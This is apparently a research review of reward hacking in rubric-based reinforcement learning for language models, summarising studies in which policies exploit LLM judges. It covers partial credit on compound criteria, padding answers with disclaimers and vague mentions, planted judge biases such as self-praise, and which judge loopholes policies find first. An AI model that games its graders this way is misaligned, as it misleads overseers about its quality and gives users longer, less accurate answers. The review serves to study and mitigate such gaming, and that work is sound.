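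The result is less extreme if the tasks are not perfect substitutes. When the measurement has no error and the worker does some of both tasks, the best bonus per unit of measured effort is

$$\alpha = B_m - B_u\,\frac{C_{mu}}{C_{uu}}$$

Here $B_m$ and $B_u$ are how much the employer gains from a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. $C_{mu}$ is the rate at which effort on one task raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and $C_{uu}$ is the rate at which effort on the unmeasured task raises its own marginal cost. Suppose $B_m$ and $B_u$ are both 1. If $C_{mu}/C_{uu}$ is 0.6, the bonus should be 0.4. If each task instead makes the other easier and the ratio is −0.6, the bonus should be 1.6.

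The parallel with a policy is loose, since a policy earns no wage and doesn't get tired. The closest equivalent to effort is probably the space in an answer, where sentences about fluids and comfort compete with a clear warning that the baby needs a doctor today. But if training improved the policy's medical knowledge, both the advice and the warning could get better, and rewarding one would help the other.

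*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a system whose reward covers only some of the attributes people value. The paper assumes that people always prefer more of each attribute and that limited resources eventually force trade-offs between them. If the system settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the reward ends up at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the system could earn more reward by taking resources from that attribute.

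For example, suppose people value the sum of four attributes, which can't be negative and whose squares can add up to at most 100. Setting each attribute to 5 gives a total of 20. A system rewarded for the sum of only two attributes would raise those to 7.07 each and let the others fall to zero, for a total of 14.1.

A second theorem gives two conditions under which optimizing the reward lowers people's true utility without limit. First, increasing any attribute must eventually lose more utility through other attributes than it adds. Second, some attribute missing from the reward must be able to fall far enough. The result holds for every reward that always increases with the attributes it covers, so changing the weights among those attributes can't prevent the loss.

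Rubric-based training only partly fits these assumptions. A yes-or-no criterion gives no further reward once an answer meets it, and training ends after a limited number of steps. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also identify two remedies. The first is to hold the missing attributes constant, which a KL penalty does crudely. The second is to update the reward regularly so that it covers whatever people currently care about most at the margin, but this guarantees improvement only if the system wastes no resources and changes little between updates.

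### How judge errors grow in training

A policy can raise its reward without improving, either by exploiting the judge's errors to earn credit for criteria it doesn't meet, or by meeting the listed criteria while getting worse in ways the list doesn't cover. Mahmoud and colleagues separated these two cases by comparing how different judges graded the same answers.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science prompts with RubricHub's machine-written rubrics. In each subject, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the answers for evaluation only. On the untrained policy's answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The stronger judge agreed on 92% of the criteria in both subjects.

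Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just started to credit. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these that the whole panel rejects:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

$N_k$ is 1 if the training judge credits criterion $k$ now but did not at the previous check, and $J_k$ is 1 if all three panel members say the answer doesn't meet it. Suppose the judge newly credits an answer about the baby for temperature (4 points), fluids (3) and follow-up (3), and the panel rejects only follow-up. The rate is 3 of the 10 newly credited points, or 30%.

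| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, most new credits were therefore wrong in the panel's view. A larger policy didn't help, since the rate for versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% in medicine and rose by about 25 percentage points.

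The rate could rise even if the policy found no new ways to exploit the judge, because once real improvements run out, a larger share of new credits will come from the judge's chance errors. But chance errors alone wouldn't explain why the weak judge's scores kept rising while the panel's leveled off. With the weak judge, HealthBench scores, which GPT-4.1 graded, rose from 21.4 to 29.3 by step 200, then fell to 27.7 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. (The paper says a quarter, which doesn't match its own scores.) With the strong judge, they reached 31.9 at step 350 and stayed close to that.

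The evidence against the strong judge is less certain. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with experts' marks on about 3,200 criteria in each subject. GPT-OSS-120B had a macro F1 of about 80, the same as the panel members, while GPT-4o-mini had 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. When GPT-OSS-120B gives credit for a criterion and the panel disagrees, either could be right, so some of the 15% to 28% may not be exploitation.

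Even the best judges make some errors. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models' judgments with human labels on 2,458 criteria. The best balanced accuracy, which counts met and unmet criteria equally, was 94.7% on research reports and 89.4% on the work of coding agents. That is about as accurate as the human annotators were before they resolved their disagreements.

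### Three kinds of false credit

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 false credits from the four runs. GPT-5.4 described why the training judge had gone wrong in each case, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into types. The examples here illustrate those types with the case of the feverish baby.

| Error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Only part of a compound criterion is met | 36.0% | The criterion requires advice on how much fluid to give and how often. The answer says only how often. |
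| Unstated content counts as stated | 34.6% | The answer says that fever can be serious in young babies. The judge infers that it tells the parent to seek urgent care. |
| The match is imprecise | 29.4% | The answer says to see a doctor if the fever lasts. The judge accepts this as an urgent referral. |

The most common specific error, at 32.9%, was accepting an answer that had one required element but lacked another. Accepting an answer that matched only the general topic made up 21.1%. The grading instructions already required judges to reject a compound criterion unless the answer met every part, so repeating the rule probably won't fix the problem.

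The weak judge gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. The policies apparently exploited the same few types of error more often, rather than new ones.

### When the judge is right but the answer gets worse

To look for gaps in the rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the untrained model with the one trained with the strong judge on medical prompts. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of 500 prompts. Without it, the panel preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4%. The judges came from the same three models both times, so the reversal comes from what they were judging rather than their capability.

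The judges without a rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several dimensions. The last column shows changes for the same trained model on HealthBench prompts.

| Dimension | Untrained | Trained | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
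| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

Judges without a rubric still had instructions that favored the untrained model's style. They were supposed to pay special attention to false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Scoring for conciseness and relevance also penalizes padding. Physicians might have weighed completeness more heavily, but no physicians compared the answers.

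A stronger judge reduced the drop in overall quality but did not eliminate it. With the weak judge, quality fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science. With the strong judge, it fell by 0.95 in medicine and 0.31 in science. Even in science with the strong judge, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons made without a rubric.

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the cause is the kind of criteria in the rubrics. A language model classified the criteria. Presence-based criteria, which an answer meets by including something, carried 90.2% of the weight. Absence-based criteria carried 8.6%, and the rest fit neither class. The next table shows how often answers met each kind before and after training.

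| Kind of criterion | Share of weight | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% | +34.9 |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% | +23.4 |
| List of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% | +18.1 |
| Specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% | +12.5 |
| Style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% | +5.7 |
| **All presence-based** | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% | +14.9 |
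| Factual correctness | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% | +2.9 |
| Keeping to limits | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% | −6.3 |
| **All absence-based** | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% | −2.0 |

Criteria that require a specific statement carried almost half of the weight, but the largest gains were on criteria that require only a disclaimer or a mention of a topic. A policy can add "consult a healthcare provider" to any answer, but it must have learned the relevant fact to make a specific statement.

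Answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Among answers to the same prompt from different points in training, those that met more presence-based criteria were longer (a correlation of 0.53) and contained more false claims (0.20). But the share of claims that were false was almost uncorrelated with the number of these criteria met (−0.01). This suggests that answers meeting more presence-based criteria contain more errors because they make more claims, not because each claim is less reliable.

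Mahmoud and colleagues describe this analysis as correlational. They didn't train a policy on rubrics with a different balance, and they ran each configuration only once. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* offers the rival explanation that adding up the marks causes much of the harm. The FORK run with heavier absence-based criteria is also evidence against a simple effect of the balance.

HealthBench doesn't settle the question either. Its physician-written criteria are more balanced, with 76.1% of the weight on presence and 22.5% on absence, and Mahmoud and colleagues consider the smaller losses on HealthBench consistent with this balance. But the policy was trained on RubricHub's rubrics, and the judges who rated quality didn't see HealthBench's criteria, so the balance of those criteria can't explain the smaller losses. A more likely reason is that answers to HealthBench prompts grew only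 from 2,067 to 3,444 characters.

### A signal for when to stop

Calling three expensive judges throughout training is often impractical. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a measure that needs only the policy itself, the self-internalization gap. At each check, the policy writes ten answers per prompt with the rubric in view. The researchers then compute how probable the policy finds those answers with the rubric and without it:

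$$\Delta = \text{average of }\left(\ell_{\text{without}} - \ell_{\text{with}}\right)$$

Each $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. If it is −0.5 with the rubric in view and −0.8 without it, the gap is −0.3. The closer the gap is to zero, the more the policy writes as it would if it could see the criteria.

The target is good by the panel's standards. The untrained model scored 75 out of 100 when given the medical criteria and 25 without them. Training with the weak judge never raised the score without the criteria above 38. The model could evidently do much of what the criteria required when given them, and training only partly taught it to do so without them.

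In all four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97. The gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's best score. The training judge's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so it gave no warning with the weak judge. Length doesn't explain the result, because answers grew most in the runs where the gap stopped closing.

The benefit of stopping on time was modest. Across the three policy sizes with the weak medical judge, the version with the smallest gap scored at most 0.13 points below the panel's best score, while the version with the highest training reward scored 0.45 to 1.81 points below it.

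The gap also doesn't measure what the rubric leaves out, because it compares the policy only with answers written to satisfy the rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end of the run, even though judges that weren't given the rubric preferred the untrained model.

### Credit for content that isn't there

*MetaRubric* looks more closely at vacuous credit, which is credit given when the required content is completely absent. In one example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after getting a stent, and whether the schedule varies by region. A criterion requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. The answer says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge still marks the criterion as met.

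The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench, this time using criteria written by physicians. They used GPT-4o-mini as the judge in one run and GPT-5.4-mini in another. In both runs, the training reward rose while scores from three stronger judges fell. Expert-written criteria evidently don't protect against a judge that gives credit too easily.

To test how far credit depends on content, the researchers took 1,000 answers that had earned credit. GPT-5.5 removed everything the criterion required from one copy of each answer but left the general remarks. As a control, it removed the general remarks from another copy and left the required content. The table shows how often each judge still gave credit.

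| Judge | Required content removed | General remarks removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

The small difference between the columns for GPT-4o-mini suggests that the required content had little influence on its marks for these answers. The 82% figure doesn't show how often GPT-4o-mini would credit answers lacking that content in general, because the researchers chose answers that had already earned credit. Some of these may never have contained the content, in which case removing it would change nothing.

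As a remedy, MetaRubric scores each criterion three times, for whether the answer satisfies the requirement, whether it contains the required content, and whether the evidence supports it, and keeps the lowest score. Removing these checks lowered performance by 1.2 points on the hard part of HealthBench and 2.6 points on a test about dental X-rays.

The full method beat ordinary GRPO on the hard part of HealthBench by 2.5 to 3.2 points across three policies. But Dr. GRPO, a variant that changes the training algorithm rather than the rubric, did nearly as well with two of the policies and slightly better with the third. Each result comes from a single run.

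### Planting biases in a judge

Real judges have many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a policy has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases instead. They scored each answer with an ordinary judge, then added a bonus of 0.5 if a second judge found a chosen feature. The feature was certain words, a blessing, praise of the answer itself, or a particular format. They recorded the ordinary score and the bonus separately, so they could see when the policy began giving up quality to get the bonus.

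They trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of prompts with detailed instructions. The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight combinations. The onset is the step at which the bonus had clearly raised the reward and the feature had become common in high-scoring answers. The odds ratio is the odds that a good answer contains the feature divided by the odds that a bad one does, measured over the first 60 steps, before any exploitation.

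| Prompts | Planted preference | Odds ratio | Onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | step 478 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | step 301 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 1.09 | step 116 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | step 460 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | step 91 |
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | step 68 |

Within each set of prompts, the policy exploited a feature sooner if it appeared more often in good answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that training initially reinforces such a feature along with the good answers that contain it. There were only six runs, but if the pattern holds, policies are likely to exploit length and disclaimers early, since good medical answers are often long and contain disclaimers.

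Difficulty affected how quickly each feature spread after the onset. Within 100 steps, most features appeared in at least 40 percentage points more answers, but the format spread much more slowly. When the researchers asked the untrained model for each feature, it produced the format in 66% of attempts and the others in at least 95%.

Exploitation also harmed the trained models. Training on HealthBench without a planted bias raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, but when training included a bonus for self-praise, the score fell to 36.1.

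Wang and colleagues then built an agent to find when exploitation began, using only the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores. It compares early and late answers, forms a hypothesis about what the policy is exploiting, and searches for the step where this started. The best version was off by an average of 20 steps over the six runs, while simpler monitors that read one step at a time missed three of the six. All six runs contained exploitation, so this comparison doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

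### Which error a policy finds first

An error in the judge affects training only if the policy produces an answer that triggers it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) therefore defines a pattern's exposure as how often the untrained policy produces it multiplied by how often the judge wrongly accepts it. Suppose 20% of answers about the baby contain a vague remark about doctors, and the judge accepts this as an urgent referral 30% of the time. The exposure is 6%. If 1% of answers falsely state that they have already given a referral, and the judge accepts this 90% of the time, the exposure is 0.9%. The policy should exploit the vague remark first, even though the judge is much better at rejecting it.

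In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The judge's error rate alone predicted that pattern in only six of these runs. Later in training, a pattern that the judge accepted more often sometimes replaced the first one.

All the exploitation occurred on hard prompts. If one rollout in a group of eight gets credit, its GRPO advantage is about 2.6, but if six get credit, each has an advantage of only 0.6. False credit therefore has the most influence when the policy rarely earns credit legitimately. If the same holds for rubrics, the urgent referral criterion would be most vulnerable when the policy hardly ever makes that referral.

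This experiment differs from rubric-based training because the judge compared answers to math problems with a reference answer. The policy also had only 1.5 billion parameters, and the researchers had to add the patterns by fine-tuning because the original policy almost never produced them.

### Features of an exploitable criterion

**Compound wording.** When a criterion combines several requirements, a judge can give full credit to a response that meets only one. Nearly a third of the false credits that Mahmoud and colleagues collected were of this kind. They don't report how many criteria were compound, so we can't tell from this whether judges make more errors on compound criteria than on simple ones. Peng and colleagues removed criteria with several independent conditions before testing their judges, which may have made the judges look more accurate than they would be on ordinary rubrics.

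The usual advice is to split such criteria. For example, Shen and colleagues would split a criterion that requires an answer to identify George Washington as the first US president and mention that he served two terms. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* also lists unsplit criteria as a defect. The new criteria should share the original points, to avoid splitting bias. But splitting can do harm when the parts are useful only together. For example, an answer that names the right medicine but the wrong dose shouldn't earn half the points.

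**Credit for mention.** Some criteria only require an answer to discuss or consider something. Disclaimers and mentions of a topic made the largest gains in training, and matching only the general topic caused a fifth of the false credits. In the deletion test, general remarks were often enough to keep the credit.

More precise verbs should make criteria harder to exploit. *MetaRubric* contrasts "considers the patient's location" with "asks for the patient's location", which an answer can't meet by noting regional differences. Its method revised 45% of the HealthBench criteria during training, and the average criterion grew from 41 to 46 words. But a new policy trained on the final rubrics, which were kept fixed, scored 9.0 on the hard part of HealthBench, compared with 10.6 for ordinary GRPO with the original rubrics. This result doesn't isolate the effect of the wording, because the final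 rubrics also included weights adjusted for a later stage of training, which may not have suited a new policy.

If a rubric gives points for content but takes none away for mistakes, a policy can gain by saying more, even when some of it is wrong. The infant rubric, for example, penalizes only one mistake, recommending aspirin. The evidence that models exploit missing penalties is that RubricHub's weights are heavily imbalanced, factual correctness fell, and false claims increased. This evidence is correlational, since no run changed only the penalties and then measured false claims.

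Experts can't list every possible mistake in advance. A general criterion such as "contains no medically incorrect statements" covers them all, but the judge must find the errors without help, and the criterion gives only one mark however many errors there are. After training, answers met such criteria 2.9 percentage points more often, compared with 34.9 points for criteria about disclaimers.
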